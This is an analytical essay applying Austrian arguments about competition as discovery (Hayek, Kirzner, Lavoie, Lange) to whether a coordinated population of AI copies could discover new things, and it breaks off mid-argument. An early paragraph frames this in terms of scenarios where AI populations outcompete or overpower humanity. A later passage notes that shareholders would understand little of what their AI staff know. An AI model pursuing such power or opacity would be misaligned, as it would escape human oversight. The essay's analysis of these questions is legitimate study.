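# Discovery through rivalry, and whether a unified population of AI copies could create new knowledge without it

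## The claim that competition creates knowledge

Several later members of the Austrian school, a tradition in economics that began in Vienna in the 1870s, hold that competition in markets creates knowledge. They include Friedrich Hayek, Israel Kirzner and Don Lavoie. In their view, rival firms and traders pass on existing knowledge, but by acting on plans that cannot all succeed, they also uncover facts that nobody would have learned without the contest. The Austrians developed this argument against central planning of whole economies. It bears just as directly on whether a very large number of copies of one AI system, all working towards one goal, could make discoveries as well as a market does.

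Suppose chemists produce a cheap new fibre that withstands great heat, and nobody yet knows what to use it for. A million separate people and firms try weaving it into roofing, fire blankets, brake pads and things that look foolish at the time. They bid against one another for a limited supply, most of them lose money, and after some years a few uses survive. Now suppose a million copies of one AI take up the fibre instead. They read everything written about it, compare notes within seconds and settle on the best plans they can think of. They waste far less, but would they also find the uses that nobody expected?

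An *instance* is a running copy of an AI model. The model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it responds. Instances with the same weights start with the same abilities and leanings, but each works on its own task with its own information. A *unified AI population* is a large set of such instances with one shared aim and fast communication. *Discovery* means learning something nobody knew before, and *rivalry* means competition in which people act on incompatible plans, so some of the plans must fail.

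Some scenarios in which AI systems outcompete or overpower humanity depend on how many AI instances can run. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and can then run a great many instances of it, which work around the clock without the quarrels and secrecy that slow human groups down. If the Austrians are right, a million instances might carry out known plans like a million workers but discover new things only as fast as a much smaller number of independent people. An AI population that cut itself off from the human economy would then lose a source of knowledge that it could not replace by thinking harder. If the Austrians are wrong, or right only about human beings with their slow speech and private motives, unity is an advantage and a coordinated AI population would be stronger than the same number of people.

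### Hayek's lecture of 1968

Hayek (2002) set out the claim in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a lecture he gave in German in 1968. He argues that nobody would hold a race, an examination or a competition for a poetry prize if they knew the winner beforehand. Likewise, competition in markets would be a wasteful way of adjusting to the facts that economic theory treats as "data" if anyone really knew them all. Hayek therefore proposes to treat competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown, or at least unused.

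The qualification at the end matters a lot for AI. If one person knows a fact that another needs, the problem is communication, and AI instances that share notes in seconds may have much less trouble with it than people do. But faster communication does not help when nobody knows the fact. Hayek moves between these two problems throughout the lecture, and much of the later Austrian work is about separating them.

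Hayek concludes that competition is worth having only to the extent that its results are unpredictable and mostly different from anything anyone could have aimed at. He also concludes that it has to hurt some people, because it works by frustrating some intentions and disappointing some expectations. When the firm that bet on roofing fails, everyone else learns that the fibre makes poor roofs. Hayek compares this to negative feedback, as in a thermostat, where errors drive the correction.

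The textbook model of "perfect competition" leaves all of this out. In that model buyers and sellers already know the relevant facts, so nobody has any reason to do what people ordinarily call competing. Hayek had objected in his 1946 lecture *The Meaning of Competition* that economists used the word in a sense that was in important respects the opposite of the everyday one. In 1968 he went further. Economists usually start from a given quantity of scarce goods, but Hayek argued that people have to discover through competition, among other things, which things are goods and how scarce or valuable they are. Before anyone has tried it, the fibre is not scarce. It becomes scarce when brake makers and blanket makers together want more than there is, and the rising price then leads other people to look for substitutes or a cheaper way of spinning it. People learn from the market's early results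 where it is worth searching. Hayek adds that the knowledge they use is largely an ability to detect certain conditions, which they could not describe in detail to a government agency and can use well only once they have learned from the market what others want and how urgently.

Hayek then contrasts markets with organisations. An economy in the strict sense, such as a household or a firm, is an arrangement in which someone uses means for a single ranked set of ends. A market order, for which he coined the word "catallaxy", has no such ranking. In his account, a market can use what all its participants know, while in an organisation only the organisers' knowledge can affect management's decisions. People in a market also serve their own ends rather than the single set that everyone in an organisation must serve.

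A unified AI population is an organisation in this sense, but the two contrasts do not apply to it equally. The point about organisers' knowledge is too strong even for human firms, where employees use their own judgement, and it applies even less to a population in which every instance is as able as the organiser and can report what it has seen almost at once. The single ranking of ends is harder to avoid because it is part of the definition. In the market, the brake maker and the blanket maker can disagree about what the fibre is for without either having to persuade the other. The AI population must settle the question by discussion, by rule or by an internal bidding scheme, and it has no independent owners whose differing wants would show what the fibre is worth. It could sell to outsiders and learn from them, but it would then depend on the market it was supposed to match.

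Hayek grants that the market produces less than people could produce if all the knowledge that anyone possessed *or could acquire* were available at one point and could be fed into a computer. Collecting every existing record would not meet this ideal, because it includes knowledge that people have yet to acquire. He regards the ideal as unattainable and thinks it unfair to judge markets by it instead of comparing them with other methods that people can actually use. This leaves his argument more open to revision than his followers sometimes allow. A large AI population would be another method, and by his own standard one would have to compare it with the market.

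Hayek treats science as the closest analogue to the market, with one difference. Scientists look for what he calls general facts, regularities that stay true, so there is ample time to establish the value of such discoveries. Competitors in a market find particular and temporary facts, such as that a port has spare cranes this month or that a town lacks a baker. Such a fact may no longer hold by the time a committee has confirmed it. An AI population that produces theorems or drug molecules has time to check its work, but one that tries to run a supply chain has to rely on knowledge that goes out of date. Success at producing theorems or molecules would therefore be fairly weak evidence that an AI population could run a supply chain.

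He also thinks the need for competition grows with ignorance. In a rich country whose techniques are mostly familiar, he calls the hope of predicting and steering development largely false, though perhaps "not completely absurd". Where people have yet to discover their resources and abilities, he finds that hope not credible. New habits spread there only if a few people are free to experiment and the majority cannot stop them. Competition then forces the rest to imitate what worked. A population that by definition agrees on its aim and confers constantly would struggle to meet the condition about the majority, because it would have to fund experiments that nearly all its members judge to be mistakes.

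Hayek says the claim that competition creates knowledge cannot be verified empirically in the cases where it is of interest. An observer who already knows the hidden facts can test it, but the result will be of little interest. When nobody knows the facts, nobody can tell how many of them the competitors missed. We can only ask, broadly, whether societies that rely on competition do better than those that do not, and Hayek, citing the history of civilisation, answers "emphatically in the affirmative". He says scientific method is in the same position, because people trust it for its results and cannot prove its superiority scientifically.

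The historical comparison is weak support by itself, because competitive societies have also differed from others in law, politics and openness to trade. But Hayek gives up on artificial tests too quickly. An experimenter who hides a known fact from a group of searchers may learn a great deal about which ways of searching find it, which is the point in dispute. Hayek would rightly insist that such tests are limited, because the experimenter has already decided what counts as a find, which nobody has done in an open market.

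### Sheer ignorance and alertness

Kirzner (1984) gave the claim a sharper foundation by asking why a clever planner could not simply search for whatever knowledge was missing. *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem* considers a single person who makes a plan, Plan A, and sees that some piece of information is lacking. The planner then makes a second plan, Plan B, to find it. If the search is worth the resources it would take, the planner carries it out; if not, the planner sensibly accepts the ignorance like any other scarcity. On this account, planning can handle missing knowledge as it handles a resource like steel.

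Kirzner answers that the person may lack far more than they realise. In his example, a planner wants to speak to someone, Z, and looks for Z's telephone number. But Z may be the wrong person to speak to, Z may be standing in the same room, or the number may already be on the list beside the planner's telephone. The search can succeed and the plan can still be a poor one. Adding another stage of search does not help, because the searcher may again overlook a better way of searching, look for something that does not matter, or have no idea that some other fact exists to be found. Kirzner calls this *sheer ignorance*, or not knowing that one does not know. *Entrepreneurship, discovery and search* (2021) also distinguishes a lack of information from a lack of awareness.

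In Kirzner's theory, people overcome sheer ignorance through *alertness*, which means noticing an opportunity they were not looking for. Kirzner (1997) describes market discovery as alert entrepreneurs noticing profit opportunities that earlier errors created and nobody suspected. *Discovery and the Deepself* illustrates the idea with a Somerset Maugham story about a verger who has lost his post at a church. He wants a cigarette, walks down a long street without finding a tobacconist, and realises that a man might do well with a shop there. He had not formulated what he was searching for, let alone where to search. Alertness is a propensity, so nobody can buy it by the hour like labour. Kirzner holds that it is not sheer luck either, because people tend to notice what it is in their interest to notice.

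The case for markets depends on that last step, which gives prices an unusual role. On a common reading of Hayek, prices pass on information. When a mine floods, for example, the price of tin jumps and users economise without hearing about the flood. Kirzner accepts this in his 1988 paper *The Economic Calculation Debate*, but insists that prices have a further function. Prices guide everyone correctly only when markets are already close to equilibrium, the state in which all plans fit together, and assuming that they are close means assuming that the problem is already solved. Wrong prices are useful because they create opportunities for profit. If the fibre sells for one sum in Lyon and twice that in Turin, anyone who sees the gap can profit from it, and acting on it moves both prices. The market therefore corrects ignorance that no participant knew about by paying people who happen to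 notice such gaps.

Kirzner concedes in the 1984 paper that economists know very little about how profit opportunities attract attention, though he thinks there is little doubt that they do. That gap may be acceptable for human traders, but the mechanism matters for AI systems because an instance owns nothing and keeps no profit. Its training and instructions direct its attention. If personal gain is essential to noticing opportunities, instances have a handicap that more computing power will not remove. If gain is only one of several ways to direct attention, designers may find others.

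Much also depends on whether searchers miss the same things. Suppose a million people search independently, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of noticing a given opportunity. On average ten will notice it, and the chance that all of them miss it is about 1 in 22,000. Now suppose the searchers are instances of one model, which has no tendency to look in the right place for one opportunity in five. The population will miss that fifth whether it has a thousand instances or a billion. These figures are invented, and real instances differ in what they have read and where they work. Those differences restore some of the independence, but how much is an empirical question.

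### Lavoie on rivalry and tacit knowledge

Lavoie, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Kirzner, centred his account of competition on the clash between people's plans. In *Rivalry and Central Planning*, Lavoie (1985) re-examined the debate over socialist planning and concluded that the planners' side had never answered the Austrians, because economists of the time used models that left out rivalry. The socialist economist Oskar Lange based his proposal for a planned economy with simulated markets on the standard model, in which everyone takes prices as given. In Lavoie's account, prices change because entrepreneurs change them.

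Rivalry produces knowledge in the form of prices. In their foreword to the book, Peter Boettke and Virgil Storr imagine a choice between building houses of brick and building them of platinum. Even if engineers judged platinum the better material, they could not tell whether it was worth using, since that depends on everything else people might do with it. In a market, others who want platinum bid for it, and their bids help set the price the builder faces. No one had that figure before the bidding, because it reflects how a great many plans conflict and comes into being when people act on those plans with their own money. Planners without rival owners could assign numbers to platinum and brick, but those numbers would not carry the same information.

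The other half of Lavoie's argument concerns *tacit knowledge*, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words. He credited the idea to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *National Economic Planning*, Lavoie (1985) used the name "knowledge problem" for what earlier Austrians had called the calculation problem. He argued that gathering more information would not be enough to solve the planner's problem, because much of the relevant knowledge depends on its context and is hard to put into words. Hayek had come to a similar view by 1979. In a passage that Kirzner quotes, he argued that people find out what they know only when they face a problem where it helps, so they could never hand all of it over in advance.

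AI changes this part of the argument more than any other. A model's weights hold a great deal that the model can use but cannot articulate, and a developer can copy them exactly. A master weaver needs years to pass on a feel for the loom and loses some of it on the way, whereas a developer can turn one skilled model into a million skilled instances in the time it takes to load a file. To that extent, one of the oldest reasons for leaving decisions to the person on the spot no longer applies. It still applies to what an instance learns on the job, which other instances get only if it writes this down or someone trains the model on it. Copying also cannot supply knowledge that arises only from conflict between plans, because that knowledge does not exist before the conflict.

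Lavoie also compared markets with scientific communities, again following Polanyi. A scientist commits years to a hunch that colleagues doubt and that the scientist cannot fully justify to them, while others commit to contrary hunches. Each side checks the other's results for errors more vigorously than its own, and the community ends up knowing things that no member knew. No director could have ordered these discoveries, because that would require knowing in advance which hunches would succeed, and a director who knew that would not need the research.

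The comparison with science supports Lavoie's claim about rivalry but makes it less dependent on markets. Scientists publish their findings and mostly do not own them, and they choose which theories to pursue without the guidance of money prices. They even share a broad aim, which is to find out what is true. If science is discovery through rivalry, then private property and prices are not necessary for every sort of discovery, and having a single aim does not by itself prevent a population from making discoveries. Such a population might have *internal competition*, contests among its own parts. Neither Lavoie nor Polanyi had any evidence on whether instances with the same weights can disagree as stubbornly as two laboratories do.

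### Do opportunities exist before anyone acts on them?

Austrian economists disagree about what an entrepreneur discovers. For Kirzner, the opportunity already exists as a gap left by earlier mistakes, like the missing tobacconist in the street. The English economist G. L. S. Shackle held that entrepreneurs create opportunities rather than find them, by imagining a future and acting to bring it about. Others, who stress judgement under uncertainty, hold that no one can observe an opportunity beforehand, and that people can identify one only after someone has acted and made a profit.

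An essay on the Mises Institute's website makes a related complaint, that Kirzner's system contains only profits and missed profits, with no losses. For Ludwig von Mises, the economist whose work Kirzner saw himself as extending, the entrepreneur faces an uncertain future and may be ruined by it. This is a reasonable complaint, since a person who merely notices a banknote on the pavement cannot lose by it, while firms that bet on the fibre can. But the two views are closer than this contrast suggests. Kirzner's 1988 paper quotes with approval a passage in which Mises describes entrepreneurs bidding according to the future prices they expect. *Creativity and/or Alertness* (Kirzner, 1999) also revisits Kirzner's earlier contrast between his own entrepreneur, who moves an unsettled economy towards balance, and Joseph Schumpeter's, who disrupts a settled one.

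The two readings have different implications for a very powerful searcher. If opportunities already exist, a single vast intelligence could in principle find them. It would need wide access to data and some protection against its own blind spots, and improving either would bring it closer to doing what a market does. Rivalry would then be valuable now because minds are limited, but more capable minds could do without it.

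If people create opportunities by acting, intelligence alone can discover less. Study can't reveal whether the public will like coats made of the fibre, because people have no settled view of such coats and will form one in response to what sellers do, how they price the coats and who is seen wearing them. The searcher has to sell some coats and wait to see how people respond. A million instances can prepare many more such trials than a human firm could, but each trial uses up material, customers' patience and calendar time.

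The second reading establishes a need for action in the world, but the Austrians tend to treat this as a need for rivals. One owner can also act, and can run contradictory trials side by side. Rivalry might matter instead because people who overrate their chances run many experiments at their own expense. According to *Entrepreneurship, discovery and search*, entrepreneurs earn low returns on average, with a wide spread, and optimistic beliefs may be part of what keeps them going. A unified population with well-calibrated estimates would decline most of these bets. It could adopt a policy of making them anyway, but it would need some way to choose among thousands of ideas that it expects to fail.

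Whether knowledge is found or made probably depends on the field. A mathematical proof is much closer to something found, because it is valid whether or not anyone writes it down and however people react to it, while a fashion, a brand or a new profession is much closer to something made.

### Witt's objection

Ulrich Witt, an economist who studies novelty and economic evolution, has called competition an *ambiguous* discovery procedure. Hayek's 1968 lecture deals mainly with everyday adjustment and expressly sets aside competition's role in technical progress. Witt objects that once innovation is included, it is no longer clear whether competition is beneficial. A new product may reward its maker and please its buyers while destroying the value of other people's skills and equipment, or doing harm that comes to light only decades later. Maugham's verger found a real gap in the market, but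 the cigarettes he sold to fill it did harm of this second kind.

Hayek would have accepted part of this. He says in the lecture that adjustment requires some people to become poorer through no fault of their own, and he calls competition a kind of impersonal coercion, but he thought the alternatives were worse. Witt disputes the inference from "competitors find new things" to "the new things serve the common good". Competitors can find new things even if those things don't serve the common good.

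This distinction is useful for the comparison with an AI population, because scenarios about AI power depend on whether the population finds what serves its own aim. It may become formidable without discovering anything that benefits anyone else. A single aim even has an advantage here, since it gives the population one standard for dropping unproductive lines of work. The disadvantage is that the population can miss discoveries whose value is apparent only by another standard, like those that one person in a market discards and a neighbour with different wants picks up.

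### Five functions of rivalry

Hayek, Kirzner and Lavoie credit rivalry with several effects, and a system might have some of them without the others. The checklist below gathers these effects from their arguments as a tool for comparing cases. The list itself is not theirs, nor is it a doctrine of their school.

- Variation: different searchers try different guesses.
- Testing: each guess meets an outcome that the guesser does not control.
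- Selection: resources move towards the guesses that worked.
- Valuation: prices show what things are worth to other people.
- Stakes: someone gains or loses by the result.

In the market for the fibre, all five occur together. Firms try roofing and brake pads; customers buy or stay away; lenders and suppliers turn to the firms that sell; the price of the fibre reflects what every other user would pay for it; and the owners of the roofing firm lose their savings. Elsewhere, only some of the five occur. Scientists have variation, testing and selection, and their reputations are at stake, but no price measures what a result is worth to others. Natural selection among animals involves no valuation. A company that offers a prize for the best suggestion gets variation and perhaps a small stake, but the managers who wanted the suggestions also judge them, so the testing is weak unless someone outside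 tries the idea.

A unified AI population can move resources quickly, so selection is the easiest of the five for it to supply. Testing depends on the field. A proof checker or a laboratory instrument gives a result that no instance controls, but a panel of instances with the same weights may only repeat the opinion of the instance that made the guess. Variation is uncertain because copies with the same weights may overlook the same things, a concern that Kirzner's work suggests. Valuation needs people or agents who want different things and can refuse a trade.

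Stakes are the hardest to classify because they have two effects that economists often treat as one. The prospect of gain keeps people attentive and working, and designers might be able to train an instance to show the same attention and effort. But losses also take resources away from people who judged badly, whether or not those people have learned anything. A bankrupt firm no longer decides what happens to the fibre. When a plan fails in a unified population, the weights that produced it still determine later decisions unless someone has built the system to prevent that.

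## Lange's planned economy with simulated markets

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange worked out how a single owner might get the results of competition without competitors. Abba Lerner developed a similar plan, and economists usually name the scheme after both. The state would own the factories, and a planning board would run a *simulated market*, in which a designer sets up prices or bidding among agents that own nothing. A unified AI population could try something similar if it wanted the benefits of a market while keeping a single aim.

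Lange was answering Mises, who had argued in 1920 that socialist planners could not calculate at all. Mises reasoned that if nobody owns machines and land privately, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Without prices, planners cannot tell which way of building a railway wastes least. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) explains that Lange replied by distinguishing two meanings of "price". In the ordinary sense, a price is the ratio at which people exchange goods in a market. In a wider sense, it is any set of terms on which alternatives are available. Lange argued that a manager choosing between materials needs prices only in the wider sense, and that a board can supply those.

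### The procedure

Under the scheme, consumers spend their wages as they like and workers choose their jobs. For machines, materials and other means of production, the board posts "accounting prices", which managers must treat as fixed. Each manager must use the combination of inputs with the lowest average cost at those prices, then set output where *marginal cost*, the cost of making one more unit, equals the posted price of the product. Whoever runs a whole industry applies the marginal-cost rule when deciding whether to build or close plants. The board raises the price of anything in shortage and lowers the price of anything in surplus. Managers and consumers then adjust, and the process continues by trial and error (Friedman, *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*).

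The heat-resistant fibre can serve as an example again, with invented figures. One hundred identical state plants make it, and brake works, blanket works and other factories order it. The engineers' handbook lists two ways of spinning it, one using more electricity and the other more labour. The electric method is cheaper at the posted prices, so every manager uses it. A plant's first tonne each day costs 12 credits, the second 14, the third 16 and so on, because the machines run harder. If the board posts a price of 20 credits for the fibre, each manager stops at the fifth tonne, which costs 20.

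| Round | Posted price (credits per tonne) | Daily output per plant (tonnes) | Total output (tonnes) | Total requested (tonnes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 500 | 1,500 | Shortage of 1,000 |
| 2 | 36 | 13 | 1,300 | 700 | Surplus of 600 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Balance |

In the first round, factories want three times as much fibre as the plants make, so the board raises the price to 36 credits. At that price, buyers drop their less urgent uses and fibre piles up in the warehouses. The board then cuts the price to 30, and output matches requests.

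Nobody on the board has to know what a tonne costs at any plant, or what a brake maker would do without it. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who recalled that people thought Lange had decisively won the argument, because a board needed only to watch its stocks. The board also discovers that supply and demand meet at a price of 30 credits, which nobody knew beforehand. This counts against the strongest form of the Austrian claim, stated in *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014), that the information needed to coordinate society cannot be created without private ownership and free enterprise. A board can create some of it, provided that the factories' requests reflect the different wants of real consumers.

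Even if we accept its assumptions, the procedure doesn't settle who goes without when supplies run short. In the first round, factories ask for 1,500 tonnes of fibre when only 500 exist. In a market, the fibre would go to whoever pays most. Cottrell and Cockshott, following Lavoie, say that Lange gives no comparable rule, so shortages could spread from plant to plant while the board looked for the right price. They conclude that the board would have to finish adjusting prices before it had a workable plan.

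### A method on nobody's list

Suppose that slag from steelworks would be a much cheaper raw material for the fibre, but nobody has tried it. With slag, a plant's first tonne each day would cost 6 credits, the second 7, the third 8 and so on. If all the plants used it, the price would settle at 20 credits and they would make 1,500 tonnes a day instead of 1,000.

Lange's procedure gives nobody a reason to find this out. At 30 credits the board sees no shortage or surplus, and its records look the same as they would if no better method existed. The managers already use the cheapest method in the handbook. A manager who wondered about slag would have to give up some output to test it, which would raise the plant's average cost and violate the instructions. The manager would have to explain the loss if the trial failed, while the state would keep the gain if it worked.

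In a market, a plant's owner has a clear reason to try slag. If fibre sells for 30 credits a tonne, the owner can use the old method to make 10 tonnes a day and a profit of 90 credits, before paying for the building and machines. With slag, the same plant would make 25 tonnes a day and a profit of 300 credits, at least until other firms copied the method and the price fell.

The scheme faces two obstacles here, which the debate often treats as one. Suppose engineers have already thought of using slag, give it one chance in ten of working, and put the cost of a trial at 50,000 credits. Success would save 10,500 credits a day across the industry even at its present output, so the expected saving would cover the cost in about seven weeks. A sensible planner would order the trial, but the scheme's rules leave no room for it. Adding a rule would fix that. But if nobody has thought of using slag,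 nobody can work out the odds, and an order to try every promising method will not help. Kirzner calls this sheer ignorance, and it is not obvious that better rules for managers would cure it.

### The Austrian reply

Mises complained in *Human Action* (1949) that the market socialists wanted people to play at markets as children play at war or trains. Cottrell and Cockshott report his view that comparing socialist managers with a company's salaried managers leaves out the capitalists, who move money from one line of business to another. Mises thought they did this job only because their own property was at risk. In Lange's economy, nobody can put their savings into slag against the handbook's advice or go bankrupt for backing something worse.

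Cottrell and Cockshott accept that decisions to start or wind up enterprises cannot be reduced to simple rules, which they think may count against Lange. They reject the idea that people decide carefully only when they face the prospect of a fortune or ruin, since experts could gain prestige when they are right and lose influence when they are wrong. They add that Mises and Hayek did not need the prospect of great wealth to put their best efforts into defending capitalism. This is a fair reply about motive, but it leaves open how quickly a committee of respected experts would take resources away from one of its own members.

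Hayek's objection was about knowledge. The worked example gave every manager a list of costs, starting at 12 credits and rising by 2, but real managers have no such list. In Boettke and colleagues' account of Hayek, people have to discover costs anew each day as local conditions change. Lange's two rules describe where competition would end up if everything else stood still, so they are little help to a manager who hasn't yet found the cheapest method. In a 1940 essay that Kirzner quotes, Hayek also pointed out that producers make much machinery and most ships and buildings to order. Several shipyards may compete to build one ferry, but the board has no stock of ferries to watch.

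For decades most economists nevertheless thought Lange had won. In their account, Mises had declared socialist calculation impossible even though Enrico Barone had already shown that a planned economy could, in theory, satisfy the same equations as a perfectly competitive market. Hayek then retreated to the weaker claim that nobody could solve so many equations, and Lange showed that planners could solve them by trial and error.

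Lavoie rejected this history. In his reading, Lange explained how an economy might balance known wants with known methods, whereas Mises and Hayek were asking how people cope when wants and methods keep changing and nobody knows the best ones. He made this charge against Lange's side in two of his book's chapter titles, "rivalry assumed away" and "rivalry ignored". According to Cottrell and Cockshott, Lavoie even criticised Hayek for mentioning "thousands of equations", because it suggested that faster computers might solve the problem.

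Lavoie's account makes the Austrian position look clearer than it probably was at the time. Kirzner agrees with him about what Mises meant, but grants that readers of the 1920 paper could easily think Mises was praising markets for keeping prices close to equilibrium. As late as 1932, Mises wrote that the main schools of economic theory differed only in how they expressed the same basic idea. In Kirzner's view, the Austrians came to understand their own theory by having to answer Lange and his allies. If so, the debate is a small example of the scientific rivalry that Lavoie described.

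Cottrell and Cockshott add that Mises had conceded that socialist calculation was possible, but only in an economy where the same events recur for ever. Lange's board does adjust to change, so Mises had not refuted him in advance. This is a good defence of Lange's part in the debate, but it does little to show that his scheme could discover things. The board reacts to changes that cause a shortage or a surplus, and an untried use for slag causes neither.

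### Lange's computer

Three decades later, in a short essay called *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange said that if he were rewriting his old argument, he would put the equations on a computer and have the answer in "less than a second". He now described both the market and his own trial-and-error procedure as ways of computing that answer. He thought the market was a slow computer, prone to swings such as the business cycle, but he still wanted to use it for distributing consumer goods and for problems too large for the computers of the time.

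In the fibre example, a computer with the right equations would go straight to 30 credits and avoid the pile of unsold fibre. It would never reach 20, because the equations do not include the slag method. In one respect the computer is worse than the original scheme, in which real consumers responded to each new price and gave the board new information. As Cottrell and Cockshott point out, rounds of adjustment inside a computer bring in no outside information. The planners must therefore already know how people would respond to prices they have never faced.

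Lange came close to the Austrian point. He wrote that present prices are a poor guide to long-term investment, because investment changes the conditions behind them. It brings new techniques and often new wants, as when the new television industry created the demand for television sets. Lange concluded that planners should take long-term investment out of the market and decide it by policy. A computer would then work out *shadow prices*, which show how much better a plan could do with one more unit of a scarce input. An Austrian would draw almost the opposite conclusion, because if people do not want television until someone offers it to them, planners have no demand for it to put into their equations.

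Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela restated the Austrian case in 2023, replying to writers who thought modern computing had made planning feasible. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023), they say that Lange mistook a knowledge problem for a computational one. With Truitt, they later applied the argument to AI. Like Lavoie, they hold that the knowledge a planner needs arises only as people produce and trade. They add that recognising a problem worth solving takes tacit knowledge, and that central planning leaves fewer people to recognise such problems. Firms can use AI too, and Boettke and colleagues hold that all firms together will always use more knowledge than a single board.

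The argument that knowledge arises from production and trade is a strong objection to Lange's computer, which can use only what people have told it. The argument that many people will recognise more than one planning board can is weaker, because it treats the board as a single decision-maker with a powerful machine. A board with a capable AI instance at every plant would have many minds looking, though they might all recognise the same things.

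### Replies from the socialist side

Cottrell and Cockshott propose planning with labour time as the measure of cost, instead of defending Lange's model, and argue that computers can handle the arithmetic. For an economy with 10 million products, they estimate that the standard method of solving the equations would take a mid-1980s supercomputer about 1.5 million years. But most products use only a few others directly. If the average is 100, a method that skips the inputs a product doesn't use would take about 17 minutes. This is a good answer to the complaint that there are too many equations, but it doesn't help with discovery, because the data in the equations describe how people already make things.

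They address discovery separately, suggesting that a planned economy could set aside an agreed share of its labour for an "innovation budget", to which enterprises or groups with new ideas could apply. Two or more agencies would allocate this budget, so that an idea rejected by one could still be accepted by another. Planners would add successful products and methods to the regular plan, and would also need the right to close enterprises no longer worth running.

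This proposal addresses the slag problem more directly than anything in Lange. Someone with a hunch could get resources for it, and consumers would decide whether to buy a new product. Its weakness is that an inventor has to convince an agency, and people often find it hard to justify their best hunches on paper. Inventors in a market may have to convince lenders too, but they have many to choose from, and some inventors can pay for their own trials. Suppose each agency, judging independently, rejects 90% of odd ideas. Two agencies would both reject 81% of them, while twenty would all reject only about 12%. A socialist economy could have twenty agencies, so this argument supports more internal competition but does not show that private ownership is essential.

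Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reply to Boettke and Candela's claim that planners cannot tell which technically possible methods are economically worthwhile. They say that optimisation does exactly this, because planners can enter a large range of possible methods and the program picks the best combination. They cite a projection that a modern supercomputer could plan five years of production for 200 million products in 22 minutes, which would allow planners to revise the plan every day.

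This answers the claim about sorting, but a program that sorts a list does not add new items to it. Dapprich and Greenwood recognise the difficulty and suggest that shadow prices could help people to find new methods. An engineer who sees that the fibre's present raw material is costly has a reason to look for a substitute. Market prices give the engineer the same reason, though neither kind of price identifies slag as a place to look. But a market also lets people back their guesses and keep the profit. Dapprich and Greenwood concede that recent proposals for computer planning do not directly explain which institutions would encourage innovation, and they expect the debate to focus increasingly on motives.

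The economists Fikret Adaman and Pat Devine start from the Austrian argument about tacit knowledge, which they accept as a criticism of Lange. Under their *participatory planning*, people would negotiate production decisions in a network of meetings, where those who stood to suffer from a factory's pollution would have a say. The meetings are meant to help people articulate what they know. Boettke and colleagues reply that tacit knowledge will be just as hard to communicate in a meeting, and that meetings take time. They are plainly right about the time, but their first objection is too hasty, because people who work on a problem together can show one another things that none of them could have written on a form.

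Participatory planning would do fairly well at valuation, because people with different wants would take part and could object. It looks less promising for discovery. A worker who suspected that slag would make good fibre would need the agreement of people who saw no reason to think so. Hayek's condition that the majority must not be able to stop the few would be met only if participants regularly agreed to fund trials that most of them expected to fail.

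### If the managers were copies of one AI

If instances of one AI model ran Lange's hundred plants, and the board told each of them to spend 5 per cent of its plant's output on experiments, the objections about motive would be much weaker. An instance has no savings to protect and no career to lose, so the board could ask it to take risks and report its failures in full. The plants could try a hundred different methods in the same month and share the results immediately, whereas rival firms might hide their failures and repeat one another's mistakes. A model might still be less alert to opportunities than an owner, but Lange's scheme would no longer discourage it from looking for them.

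Hayek's point about unknown costs would also become less serious, because the instances could continually measure costs by varying how they ran the machines, and the handbook would improve every day. Mises's point about capital would still apply, but more narrowly, because if the board took the experimental budget away from a failing plant, it could only give it to another copy of the same manager.

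If the board orders plants to experiment, their managers must still choose what to try. Some plant will soon test slag if the model gives it a one in ten chance of working, but the managers of all hundred plants will probably put it near the bottom of the list if the model gives it one in a million. If the idea never occurs to the model, no plant will test it. The board could make some plants try methods at random, but there are far more bad methods than plants. Human eccentrics do better than a random draw when they have noticed something that other people have not. An instance at a plant next to a steelworks might likewise notice the slag heap and wonder about it. It would then need the freedom to run a trial even if the other instances thought the idea was poor.

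The objection about valuation depends on who the customers are. Lange kept real consumers, who could refuse to buy a product, but an AI population that supplied only itself would have no outside customers. Auctions among the instances might reveal differences in what they knew. But if every instance undervalued the fibre in the same way, they would all ask for too little of it, and the board would see supply and demand in balance and leave the price unchanged.

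## A firm staffed entirely by copies of one AI

Lange's managers answered to a state planning board. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) instead imagines a private company in which AI systems that can do almost any human job replace everyone from the engineers to the chief executive. Patel, a podcaster, developed the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He says he is only 25 per cent sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. It is still useful because it describes a unified AI population working within an economy and suggests where that population's new ideas would come from.

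### Copying and merging

Patel's example is Google, which now has to find and train good engineers one at a time. If it had an AI as skilled as its best engineer, it could run a million copies, each with the same tacit knowledge. Google could spread the cost of training over all the copies, so it could afford to train the AI far more deeply than anyone trains a person. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. AI versions of the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would replace 30,000 middle managers, review the code and answer customers.

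A central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would send out specialised copies and then absorb what they had learned. The copies might pass this on through written summaries or the models' internal representations, or the firm might edit the central AI's weights directly. Patel thinks it could make sense to spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one AI. It might, for example, simulate regulators' reactions before deciding whether to buy eBay. Since every copy would share the firm's goals, the firm would avoid the *principal-agent problem*, in which employees pursue their own interests instead of their employer's. Patel expects a worse version of the problem between the firm and its outside shareholders, because the shareholders would understand almost nothing of what their AI staff knew.

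Patel also expects the firm to invent more than human firms do, based on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that a society's inventiveness depends largely on how freely information moves among many engaged minds. Information would move freely among millions of copies that shared everything, but Henrich was writing about people who had led different lives. The history of human societies cannot show whether a million copies would count as a million minds or as one mind doing many things at once. Patel also mentions a reason not to merge the copies completely. Having to put thoughts into a limited number of symbols forces a mind to compress what it knows into something useful, so firms may want to keep that limit.

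### A slow check on a fast planner

A company that can copy any talent it needs has little reason to pay another company for it. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people form companies when doing so is cheaper than negotiating a new contract for every task. Copies of one mind should cost very little to coordinate, so Patel expects firms to grow much larger. But Patel does not think that one firm must absorb the whole economy, for a reason he takes from the essayist Gwern Branwen.

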